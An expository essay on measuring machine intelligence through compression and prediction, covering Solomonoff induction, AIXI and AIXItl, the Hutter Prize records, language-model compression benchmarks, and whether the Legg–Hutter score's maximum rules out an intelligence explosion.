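A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding an "e" to a text makes the compressed file 2 bits longer and adding a "q" makes it 9 bits longer, the compressor in effect treats "e" as 2^7, or 128, times more probable. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that developers train language models to minimise the sum of −log2 p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This sum is roughly the text's compressed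 length in bits, so the training objective is also a compression objective.

The 152 bits do not include the predictor itself, which the sender must also transmit if the receiver has no copy. Much of the disagreement about practical tests is over whether to count the predictor's size.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much compression depends on the kind of predictor. A list of 74 numbers between 0 and 255 takes 592 bits uncompressed. Parts of the list look arbitrary, but it also contains one run that increases by 3, another by 1 and another by 5. The common compression program gzip, which looks for repeated strings and uneven frequencies, makes the list longer. A language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits. The model uses only 2 bits for the last number of the run that increases by 3, but 11 bits for the next number, where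 a new run begins without warning. A short program that describes each run takes 320 bits.

### Solomonoff induction

Programs can describe any pattern a computer can generate, and Solomonoff induction uses all programs at once. Each program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), as in AIXI's universal prior. Solomonoff induction discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output it. If only two programs remained, a 10-bit program that outputs 0 next and a 13-bit program that outputs 1 next, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of 0.

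Mixing predictors this way makes the compressed file only slightly longer. Suppose eight predictors start with equal weights of 1/8. The mixture gives any text at least one eighth of the probability that the best predictor gives it, so its compressed file is at most log2 8 = 3 bits longer than the best one's, however long the text. In general, the file is at most log2(1/w) bits longer, where w is the best predictor's starting weight. In Solomonoff induction, if the process behind the data takes 1,000 bits to describe, not knowing it in advance adds about 1,000 bits in total. Over an endless sequence, the average error per symbol goes to zero. No computer can run the full procedure, for the same reason that none can run AIXI.

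Solomonoff induction only makes forecasts. AIXI also chooses actions, by forecasting what would follow each one it could take, including the reward. Hutter expected AIXI to become roughly an ordinary predictor when its only possible action is to name the next symbol and a right answer earns a reward. But he warned that "things are not that simple" and did not carry over all of Solomonoff's guarantees. His *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls prediction a key ingredient of AIXI, while planning comes from a separate part of the definition.

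### Sequence puzzles and conversation

In the late 1990s the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used these ideas to design the C-test. Each item is a sequence of letters to continue. The sequence a, d, g, j is easy, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder because it alternates between two patterns. An item's difficulty is the complexity of its simplest rule, measured by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time and is therefore computable. Hernández-Orallo excluded items for which another rule of similar complexity would give a different answer. People who took the test got fewer items right as the complexity rose, and their total scores correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

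Legg and Hutter observed that in Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which people continue a series of shapes, the simplest pattern that explains the shapes always predicts the right answer. So complexity is a reasonable measure of how hard a puzzle is for people. A machine's result is harder to interpret, because a small program that tries simple rules one after another might do well on letter sequences and be unable to do anything else.

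At about the same time, David Dowe and Alan Hájek wanted to add a requirement to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The machine would also have to hold its knowledge in compressed form. Ned Block's lookup-table machine would pass the ordinary test but fail this one, because its table is not compressed. The Legg–Hutter score cannot make this distinction because it depends only on behaviour. But Dowe and Hájek's test requires someone to look inside the machine and decide how much compression is enough.

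### Text compression and the Hutter Prize

Matt Mahoney, a programmer who writes compression software, proposed in 1999 to test machine intelligence by how well a program compresses a text file, rather than by conversation. A predictor that knew the true probability of every reply in human conversation could hold a conversation by choosing replies with those probabilities. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia, as it stood in March 2006. He gives the example of speech recognition, where a program can tell "recognize speech" from "reckon eyes peach" because the phrases differ greatly in probability, though they sound nearly alike.

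Hutter has offered prize money for the same task since 2006, at first for a tenth of the file and since 2020 for all of it. Entries get about 50 hours and 10 GB of memory. The score includes the size of the decompression program, so an entrant who hides Wikipedia inside the program gains nothing. An entry that shrinks the record by x% earns x% of €500,000, with a minimum of 1%. As of April 2026, Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed these records, from which the bits per character follow by arithmetic:

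| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (before the prize) | phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the current record, having compressed the file to about one ninth of its original size. At least one later entry exists, *cmix-obias*, but its description gives no final size.

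The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* states that "compression ratios can be regarded as intelligence measures", but the history of the records makes this hard to accept for the prize itself. The smallest compressed file shrank by 5% between 2019 and 2024, while language models went from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, says nobody knows whether the winning programs learn grammar, meaning or only formatting, and that they often exploit Wikipedia's markup and conventions. The prize's rules even allow programs that fail on every other file. *fx2-cmix* lists changes that include some language processing and a new order for the articles. Reordering the articles of one particular file is clever engineering but hardly a general ability.

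*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that the prize excludes modern AI almost automatically because it counts the program's size toward the total. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The pretrained neural component of *cmix-obias* takes up 23,002 bytes. Even the leader of Mahoney's table, which doesn't have the prize's limits on time and memory, is a small neural network called nncp. Its total of 107,261,318 bytes is 2.8% below Mahoney's figure for fx2-cmix.

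The essay proposes scoring predictions of future Wikipedia edits. Nobody could memorise the answers, so the size of the model would no longer matter. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and would score only for the additional bits they saved. I think this is a much better test of intelligence, although having the latest news would also raise an entrant's score.

### Language models as compressors

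Language models are excellent compressors if the size of the model is not counted. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) showed that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, the specialised formats. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models and found that average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost linearly as the models compressed new text better. This is good evidence that compression and benchmark scores are correlated among models trained in similar ways, but the correlation may not hold for a system built differently or optimised for compression alone.

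Yoran and colleagues made the test stricter. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model sees a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. A wrong program gets no credit. Some of the sequences are snippets of audio, text and human DNA, usually 128 bytes long, and the researchers generated the others from simple rules.

The 2024 models did badly. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the text snippets, 50% of the DNA and 45% of the artificial sequences, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so for 6.5%, 25% and 33%. Even the correct programs were on average longer than gzip's output. In a sample that the researchers read, over 95% of the correct programs for natural data just repeated the input in some form. The researchers also trained a smaller model on a million artificial examples. It solved 92.5% of the artificial sequences, with programs about half as long as gzip's output, but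 almost none of the natural ones.

These models are two years old, and stronger ones may do much better. The results on artificial sequences are more informative, because the researchers knew that a short program existed for each one. Nobody knows whether 128 bytes of speech or prose can be produced by a much shorter program. A model's training on English may help it predict the prose well, but a program that prints the snippet would have to contain any knowledge of English it used, which would take far more than 128 bytes. Progress on the benchmark can stop once the programs are as short as possible, although Yoran and colleagues say that it cannot saturate by definition. Their reason is that nobody can compute the shortest program, but this means only that nobody could tell when the programs had reached that length.

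*SuperARC* (2025), by Hector Zenil and colleagues, also tests whether models can find the rule behind short sequences. They found that newer language models did not reliably beat older ones, and that their own method, which combines neural networks with a search through small programs, did better. But they built the test and their method on the same theory, and such a search is practical mainly for short sequences. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more generally that language models pick up statistical regularities and don't recover the programs behind the data. On this view, self-improvement and a singularity are not near unless systems learn to build explicit symbolic models.

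Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues defend nearly the opposite view. Suppose a network trains on flips from thousands of coins, each with its own bias. To predict a new coin well, it must estimate the coin's bias from the flips so far, so after 70 heads and 30 tails it should give heads a probability of about 0.7. A perfectly trained network therefore behaves like a Bayesian mixture of all the sources in its training data, without being programmed to. If the sources are varied enough, this mixture comes closer to Solomonoff's. Genewein and colleagues review experiments in which networks matched exact Bayesian predictions on fairly complicated sources.

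They also report contrary evidence from tests by Falck and colleagues, which found that leading language models systematically violate a condition of Bayesian consistency. A consistent Bayesian's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. The theory applies only to a network with enough capacity and perfect training. Even such a network can't learn to predict a source from examples in the prompt if the training data gave that source no weight.

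I don't think the KoLMogorov Test settles this dispute. It shows that models often cannot write down a rule, but a system can predict with a rule it cannot state, just as most people speak grammatically but could not write a grammar of their language.

### What an explosion would look like in bits

Randomness in data limits how much it can be compressed. For 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 needs 1,000 bits. One that gives heads 0.8 needs about 522 on average, and one that gives heads 0.9 needs 469. No predictor can average fewer, because the flips are random. (The predictor that needed only 152 bits was right about every symbol.) Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 saves 478 bits, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only 53 more.

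So intelligence on this measure cannot grow without limit, and a graph of file size would flatten even if the systems compressing the file improved faster and faster. Future systems can only reduce the prize file from 0.886 bits per character to a minimum set by its shortest possible description. The length of that description is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed.

But a small gain in bits may reflect a large gain in understanding. For example, a physics textbook might compress to 500,000 bits and end with 100 four-choice exercises, each followed by its correct answer. A reader who has learned how physicists write but not how physics works has to guess the answers, so each one takes 2 bits to encode. A reader who can solve every exercise saves those 200 bits, which is only 0.04% of the compressed file, because most of the file encodes wording that both readers predict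 equally well.

An intelligence explosion could therefore have almost no effect on total file size. It would be easier to detect with data in which hard reasoning determines a large share of the symbols, such as answers to unsolved problems or results of new experiments. But the score would then depend heavily on the choice of data, much as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the weights of the environments.

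### Prediction without goals

The main objection to all these tests is that compression is passive. A compressor has no goals and is never affected by the results of a decision. A perfect predictor of games between average chess players predicts their blunders along with their good moves, so if it plays the most likely moves, it plays like an average player.

More data of the same kind does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and the hospital records leave out how sick each patient was. Patients who took the drug will die more often, even if it works. Someone using the records would be right to predict more deaths among patients on the drug, but wrong to withhold it for that reason. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, cites work by Pedro Ortega and others showing that observing someone else's behaviour can leave out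 the causal information needed to learn to make decisions. An agent that gives the drug to randomly selected patients avoids this problem.

Catt and colleagues (2023) gave a partial reply to the objection with an agent called Self-AIXI. AIXI works out its best action at every later step of every possible future. Self-AIXI instead uses a second predictor to forecast its own behaviour. It estimates the reward it would collect by taking each available action and then behaving as forecast, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Its choices become new data about itself, so its forecasts improve along with its behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a model of the self and a model of the environment. It adds that human planning arguably works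 this way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI converges to the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, provided it explores enough. But Meulemans and colleagues exposed a problem with these assumptions by constructing cases in which such an agent never learns to plan well because it starts with a dogmatic, pessimistic belief about its own future behaviour.

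For example, suppose an agent can stay in a room for a reward of 0.1, or go through a door and find two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. AIXI works out that it would pull the good lever, so it goes through the door. If Self-AIXI starts out believing that it would pull the good lever only 5% of the time, it values the door at 0.05 and stays in the room. Because it never reaches the levers, it never learns that it would pull the good lever.

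*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says that Catt and colleagues made unjustified assumptions in their proof, and suggests repairing it by having the agent pick a random action in a small fraction of rounds. The agent then sometimes goes through the door, sees itself pull the good lever and corrects its forecast. The paper proves that, with this change, Self-AIXI comes within a small margin of the best possible behaviour in the long run. However, the agent keeps making random moves, which would be dangerous near a cliff.

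The reply largely refutes the claim that prediction has nothing to do with planning, but it doesn't turn a passive compression test into a test of agency. Self-AIXI still needs rewards, has to compare actions and learns from its own behaviour, and compressing a fixed file involves none of these. The Google DeepMind report accepts that even a nearly universal predictor would need something extra for planning and decisions, and leaves open how far current training methods supply it.

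### Where the two kinds of measure disagree

Two agents with the same excellent predictor compress every file equally well, so they get the same score on a compression test, even if one always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward and the other always chooses the one with the lowest. On the Legg–Hutter measure, the first agent would score near the top and the second near the bottom.

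The measures also give different results for knowledge that doesn't affect rewards. For example, a screen might show an intricate but predictable pattern while an agent earns rewards by pressing one of two buttons. An agent that has worked out the pattern compresses the record of this world far better than one that ignores the screen, but both earn the same reward if they know which button to press.

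A chess program that gets a faster computer and searches more moves ahead wins more games, but it doesn't get better at compressing Wikipedia. Self-improvement could likewise come from better search and better decisions built on the same predictor, and a compression test might not measure most of that improvement. Conversely, a system could become far better at forecasting text without learning to use its forecasts to achieve anything.

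## Whether a highest possible score rules out an explosion

AIXI's place at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale suggests a short argument against an intelligence explosion:

1. Intelligence is what the Legg–Hutter score measures.
2. The score has a maximum, which no agent can exceed.
3. Therefore intelligence cannot grow without limit.

Hutter says that "at face value" the maximum score makes an intelligence explosion impossible, then gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. The maximum would rule out only endless growth, so intelligence could still rise quickly to a finite level far above that of people. The argument doesn't adequately support even this limited conclusion, which depends on which numbers represent intelligence and on whether the Legg–Hutter score is a good measure of it.

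### Games with a best way to play

Hutter starts with worlds that contain a single game. In noughts and crosses, some strategies never lose, and a program can easily learn one by playing against itself. After that, a faster computer lets the program move sooner but not play better, so a speed explosion in this world would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

Chess also has a best way to play. In principle, a program could find it by following every line of play to the end and working backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move, but there are too many lines for this to be feasible. Hutter guesses that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player. He points out that anyone can design a game too large to play perfectly even with all the matter in the accessible universe. Programs can keep getting better at such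 a game without ever playing it perfectly.

The Legg–Hutter scale resembles chess in this respect. Leike and Hutter showed that no computable policy reaches the maximum score, which AIXI attains, but that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. Their proof uses a program that stores AIXI's first k actions in a table and then acts arbitrarily. They assume that later rewards count for less and less, so if k is large enough, the program loses almost nothing by acting badly after round k. The proof doesn't show how to build such a program, because nobody can compute the entries in the table. The two results together imply that for every program there is a better one, so there is an endless series of programs whose scores get closer and closer to AIXI's.

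### The same progress on different scales

The choice of scale determines whether a series of shrinking gaps amounts to unlimited progress. Hutter supposes that perfect chess has intelligence 1 and that the best program at time t has intelligence I = t. The programs reach 1 at t = 1 and nothing dramatic happens. Measuring the same programs by 1/(1 − I) would rank them in the same order, but the score would go to infinity at t = 1.

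Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a program at t + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t, and a program at 1 seems a thousand times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more. This reasoning assumes that equal steps on the original scale are equal steps in intelligence, which is the point in dispute. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can turn a useless program into a useful one. If a task requires 1,000 correct steps in a row, a program that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts.

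The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this problem affects almost every measure of AI progress. Even if people agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. His example is the Elo rating used in chess. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. Suppose that a chess program plays the same old opponent every year, and there are no draws:

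| Year | Games won | Odds of winning | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 | 800 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 | 1,200 |

The program's odds of winning grow exponentially and its Elo rating grows linearly, while its share of games won has almost stopped rising. Ord says researchers sometimes contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could just as well have called the chess progress exponential.

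Some conclusions do not depend on the scale used. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either of them grows without bound, the other does too. Odds and Elo are similar because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, though more slowly. If the odds showed singular growth, so would the Elo rating, and by the same date. Whether growth is faster than exponential can still depend on which measure is used. The share of games won is not similar to either, because it cannot exceed 100%. Hutter's I and 1/(1 − I) are dissimilar for the same reason, so whether his chess programs have a singularity depends on which of them is used.

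Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, one quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a *coordinate singularity*, which came from the way the equations measured space and time. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is *essential*, meaning that no change of coordinates removes it.

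An engineer might measure a machine by its average running time between failures. If the machine's reliability rises to 100%, this time becomes infinite, but the machine has only stopped failing. A child learning noughts and crosses goes through the same kind of singularity. The child loses one game in ten at first, then one in a hundred, and then none, so the average number of games between losses goes from 10 to 100 to infinity.

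Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Ord compares it to the time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system with a horizon of 16 hours completes a one-hour task 95.8% of the time, and one with a horizon of 160 hours does so 99.6% of the time. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at this kind of task, however long the task was.

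METR's current tasks take people up to 16 hours, and METR says nobody should use them to estimate longer horizons. But Ord's point would hold even if METR had an unlimited supply of longer tasks, because the tasks are routine professional work on a computer. A system that never failed at them might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

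A measure of resources can also become infinite without a matching rise in ability. Ord's example is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. On problems without such a check, a system might stop improving even with unlimited effective compute.

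Rescaling therefore weakens the ceiling argument, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion. If the Legg–Hutter score is replaced with the reciprocal of its distance from the maximum, the scores of ever better programs have no upper limit. But the programs are the same as before, so the new scale is no reason to find their progress more impressive.

### What a small lead is worth

One way to choose between scales is to see what happens when agents compete. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in score might decide who survives or holds power. He compares this to winner-takes-all sports decided by a split second, but admits the analogy is weak.

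Repetition can make a small advantage decisive. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins a majority of 10,000 independent rounds almost 98% of the time. In most contests, though, the rounds are not independent, and the loser can learn from the winner.

The Legg–Hutter weights provide a better argument for Hutter's suggestion. Success in any one complicated world, like success in chess or city driving, adds almost nothing to the score. An agent could therefore completely dominate the real world with a lead in score too small to measure. However, the same lead could come from better results in an imaginary world, and the agent with the higher score might then lose every contest in the real one. If such small differences can matter this much, and the score doesn't show which worlds they come from, it is a poor guide to power in the real world.

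Samuel Alexander (2019) makes a related objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He says that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in the environments of 100 bits or fewer. A system that had mastered those could barely raise its score by mastering far more complicated ones.

Alexander doesn't prove this, and the figure of 100 is doubtful, because complicated environments can have a lot of weight together even when each has little. Suppose 30 bits of program can set up a world with a hidden pattern that an agent can learn by trial and error, and another 1,000 bits specify the pattern. There are 2^1000 such worlds, each with a weight of at least 2^(−1030). Together they weigh at least 2^(−30), as much as a single 30-bit world. An agent that is good at learning patterns scores higher in all of them.

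A weaker version of the objection is true. The weights add up to at most 1, so for any margin, however small, some finite list of environments determines every agent's score to within that margin. Progress in the infinitely many other environments cannot raise the score by more than the margin.

### Changing the reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine. In the earlier example with two buttons, pressing left scored higher because Left World had the greater weight. On a reference machine where Right World has the shorter program, pressing right would score higher.

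*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, describes his proof that for any environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in that environment. One such machine reserves the one-bit program "1" for the chosen environment and requires every other program to begin with the same 20 bits, starting with a 0. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than one millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue would rank among the most intelligent agents ever built by this measure.

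Alexander shows with a simple proof that it would be a mistake to measure intelligence by a single environment. If an environment involves no chance, then for any agent there is another that ignores everything it sees, repeats the actions the first agent took there, and earns the same reward. For example, a recording of a grandmaster's moves would score as well as the grandmaster against an opponent who always replied to the same moves in the same way.

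Leike and Hutter studied how the choice of reference machine affects AIXI. AIXI uses a reference machine to set its starting beliefs, and it is certain to have the highest score only if the measure uses the same one. They constructed a machine that gives AIXI what they call a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

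With one choice of weights, AIXI assigns probability 10/11 to losing all future reward if it ever departs from a given policy. Even if departing would otherwise earn the full reward of 1, the expected reward for it is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience doesn't correct this belief, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that follows the policy. Suppose AIXI has to predict a series of bits and the policy gets every third one right. If AIXI values rewards beyond the next one, it can go on being right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

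This construction has several consequences for the Legg–Hutter score:

- An AIXI built on an unfavourable reference machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on another machine.
- If one fixes AIXI and changes the measure instead, AIXI can score almost 0 while other policies score almost 1. One only has to give nearly all the weight to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to permanent misery and any other first action leads to permanent bliss.
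- Every computable policy comes as close as one likes to the maximum on some reference machine. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

With some machines, the scale also has large gaps. Leike and Hutter give an example in which every policy scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, depending only on its first action. A designer could therefore take an agent from nearly the bottom of the scale to nearly the top by changing its first action. In another of their constructions, all policies get the same score, which is therefore the maximum. The agent lives for a fixed number of rounds and has two buttons. Every world comes with copies in which the buttons' meanings are swapped in some or all of the rounds, and all the copies have equal weight, so no choice of buttons is better on average than any other.

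Prediction and compression are much less sensitive to the reference machine. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence. The predictor receives every correct answer, so it can recover from bad starting probabilities, whereas AIXI receives only the results of its own actions.

### Looking for a natural machine

These machines can be criticized as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a given ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short additional program. The dogmatic machine easily passes half of this test, since it needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine while making AIXI obey the chosen policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. The ordinary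 machine needs roughly as many bits to imitate the dogmatic one as it takes to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The proposal also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice by averaging over how easily all universal machines imitate each other, but the average he needed does not exist.

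Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest another requirement. They allow negative rewards, and they want the reference machine to give each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, and an agent that mistakes punishments for rewards scores the negative of what it would otherwise have scored. This requirement is reasonable, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Alexander and Hutter show how to make any reference machine symmetric by adding one bit to each program. Doing this to the machine built around chess puts nearly all the weight on chess and a version of chess in which the aim is to lose.

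Giving all environments equal weight doesn't help either. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proved a "no free lunch" result for a version of the score that uses finite machines. Such results show that, under certain conditions, equal weights give all agents the same score. This happens because for every environment in which a past pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks, so learning from the past has no value on average. A measure can reward learning only if it gives some environments more weight than others.

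Alexander and Hutter propose to treat the dependence on the reference machine as a feature. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and one could measure each by choosing a suitable machine. For chess intelligence, this would be a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a sensible way to use the formula, but it gives up the single scale with one maximum that the ceiling argument needs. Every reference machine has a highest score, but policies that score near it on one machine may score near the bottom on another, so any claim that a system is close to the ceiling has to specify the machine.

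### Measures with no highest number

Other researchers have proposed measures with no maximum score. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) objects that easy environments count for more than difficult ones in the Legg–Hutter score. It arranges environments into a series of sets of increasing difficulty and defines an agent's intelligence as the position of the most difficult set the agent can pass. Mastering a harder set therefore raises the agent's position, rather than adding a small amount to a score already near its maximum. Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, the version for finite machines also includes how many time steps the agent needs.

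A guessing game illustrates the idea. In each round an evader picks 0 or 1, and a predictor guesses which. The predictor wins if it guesses correctly in every round from some point on. No computable predictor can beat every computable evader, because an evader can run a copy of the predictor and pick the opposite of its guess. But a predictor with enough time can beat every evader that keeps to a known time limit. It goes through a list of all programs that keep to the limit, discards each one that gets a bit wrong, and predicts with the first one left. It eventually reaches the right program. A predictor with more time can beat slower and more elaborate evaders, but no time limit is high enough for it to beat them all.

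Alexander and Hibbard developed this in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), where they measure an agent by how fast running time grows in the evaders it defeats. An evader's running time might grow with the number of rounds n as n², n³ or 2^n, and 2^n eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. If the powers n, n², n³ and so on took positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, no whole number would be left for 2^n. *Ordinals* provide a position for it because they continue after all the whole numbers with a first infinite position, then a second, and so on.

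Alexander and Hibbard regard Hibbard's original way of measuring growth as somewhat arbitrary, and they survey alternatives. One sorts running times into broad classes, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. Others use hyperreal and surreal numbers, which include infinite values. The score therefore depends again on the choice of scale, and the same victories can receive quite different numbers.

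These examples show that a measure of intelligence need not have a maximum. They are weaker evidence that intelligence itself is unlimited. The predictor in the guessing game can rise through the hierarchy by running the same simple procedure for longer, so its rise might be better described as a speed explosion. Even if a series of predictors rises forever in Hibbard's hierarchy, its Legg–Hutter scores stay below 1. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, and their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

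Alexander's own proposal does without numbers. He treats environments as voters in an election between two agents, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. The difficulty is how to combine the votes. Kenneth Arrow proved that when finitely many voters rank three or more candidates, no voting rule can satisfy two modest conditions unless one voter is a dictator who always gets their way. The conditions are that a unanimous preference prevails, and that the outcome between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. (Alexander has three candidates, because environments can also vote that the agents are equally intelligent.)

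With infinitely many voters, other rules exist. Each one corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, which specifies the groups of voters that are large enough to win. For any group, either it or the group of all other voters wins, but not both, and the voters shared by any two winning groups also form a winning group. If the ultrafilter is *free*, no single environment is a dictator.

The resulting comparison ranks any two agents consistently, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so an agent gains no more from earning 10,000 extra reward in an environment than from earning 0.00001 extra. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 wouldn't change the task. But the method is useless in practice because nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, even though mathematicians can prove that they exist. Different ultrafilters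 also rank agents differently.

The election also shows that intelligence can have a ceiling even when agents are not given scores. Suppose that every environment begins by displaying its place in the list, and that each has a best way to play. An agent that recognised each environment and played it perfectly would never lose a vote, so no agent could rank above it.

### Ceilings in the real world

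The ceiling argument is partly right. Once somebody has fixed the tasks and their importance, there may be a best way to act that no amount of intelligence can improve on. For example, the second player at noughts and crosses cannot force a win, however clever that player is. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.

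But the existence of a highest possible score doesn't imply that people act in anything close to the best possible way. Growth that must eventually stop can still be very fast before it does. Ord notes that exponential growth is often a good description of the early part of a process that later levels off, and the same could be true of growth faster than exponential. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model that ignores it could still describe most of the rise accurately.

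Ord also lists several ceilings that a real system might reach long before it reasoned perfectly. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best program for the same hardware. Training data may lack the information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Progress could also stop early because of flaws in the system that began the process. A machine that needed the resources of many stars would have to wait a very long time for them, because our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion. Ord complains that people who discuss recursive self-improvement sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Different explosions might stop at different levels, all well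 short of those limits. These lower ceilings depend on time, memory and energy, which the Legg–Hutter score leaves out.

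## What a finite computer can reach

No computer can run AIXI, so we can learn little about real machines from its place at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale. Hutter tried to address this with AIXItl, a version of AIXI with fixed limits on computation. It considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per round. He wanted it to do at least as well as any program within those limits.

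### A vote among programs

Hutter first tried restricting AIXI's hypotheses to environments that a short program can compute quickly. But the restricted agent still plans as AIXI does, by examining every possible future, and he could show only that it would beat other agents that plan the same way. Such agents play chess poorly, because a program that follows every line of play can't look many moves ahead in a reasonable time.

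AIXItl instead chooses among policies in rounds. Every program of up to l bits is a candidate. In each round, a candidate has t steps to output an action and an estimate of the future reward its policy would earn. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. All the candidates then receive the result, including those whose actions AIXItl did not take.

Under the rules so far, a bad program could win every round by printing an enormous estimate. Hutter therefore admits a program only if a proof, no longer than a third fixed limit, shows that its estimates never exceed its policy's expected reward under AIXI's average over all computable environments. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, but a program can safely underestimate it. If rewards are never negative, the program can simulate some of the environments for a while, add up the rewards, and stop, since the rest could only raise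 the total. Before the first round, AIXItl writes out every possible string of the permitted proof length, checks which ones are valid proofs, and keeps the programs shown to meet the condition.

Hutter proved that no admitted program ever gives a higher estimate than the one AIXItl follows. This guarantee covers only provable estimates, which may be well below what a program would really earn. Suppose two programs recommend different actions. Program A would earn 0.6, but its highest provable estimate is 0.2. Program B would earn 0.5, and its highest provable estimate is also 0.5. AIXItl follows B, although A would earn more.

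A serious weakness is that a program can perform well without provable estimates. The best Go programs justify their moves with estimated chances of winning, but nobody can prove that these estimates are never too high, so such a program would probably have to enter the vote with an estimate near zero. Hutter doubts that a complex policy could produce good decisions without any justification, but admits that the justification may not yield a provable estimate. He also points out that a program may be unable to continue a strategy that another program began, just as chess players find it hard to take over someone else's game.

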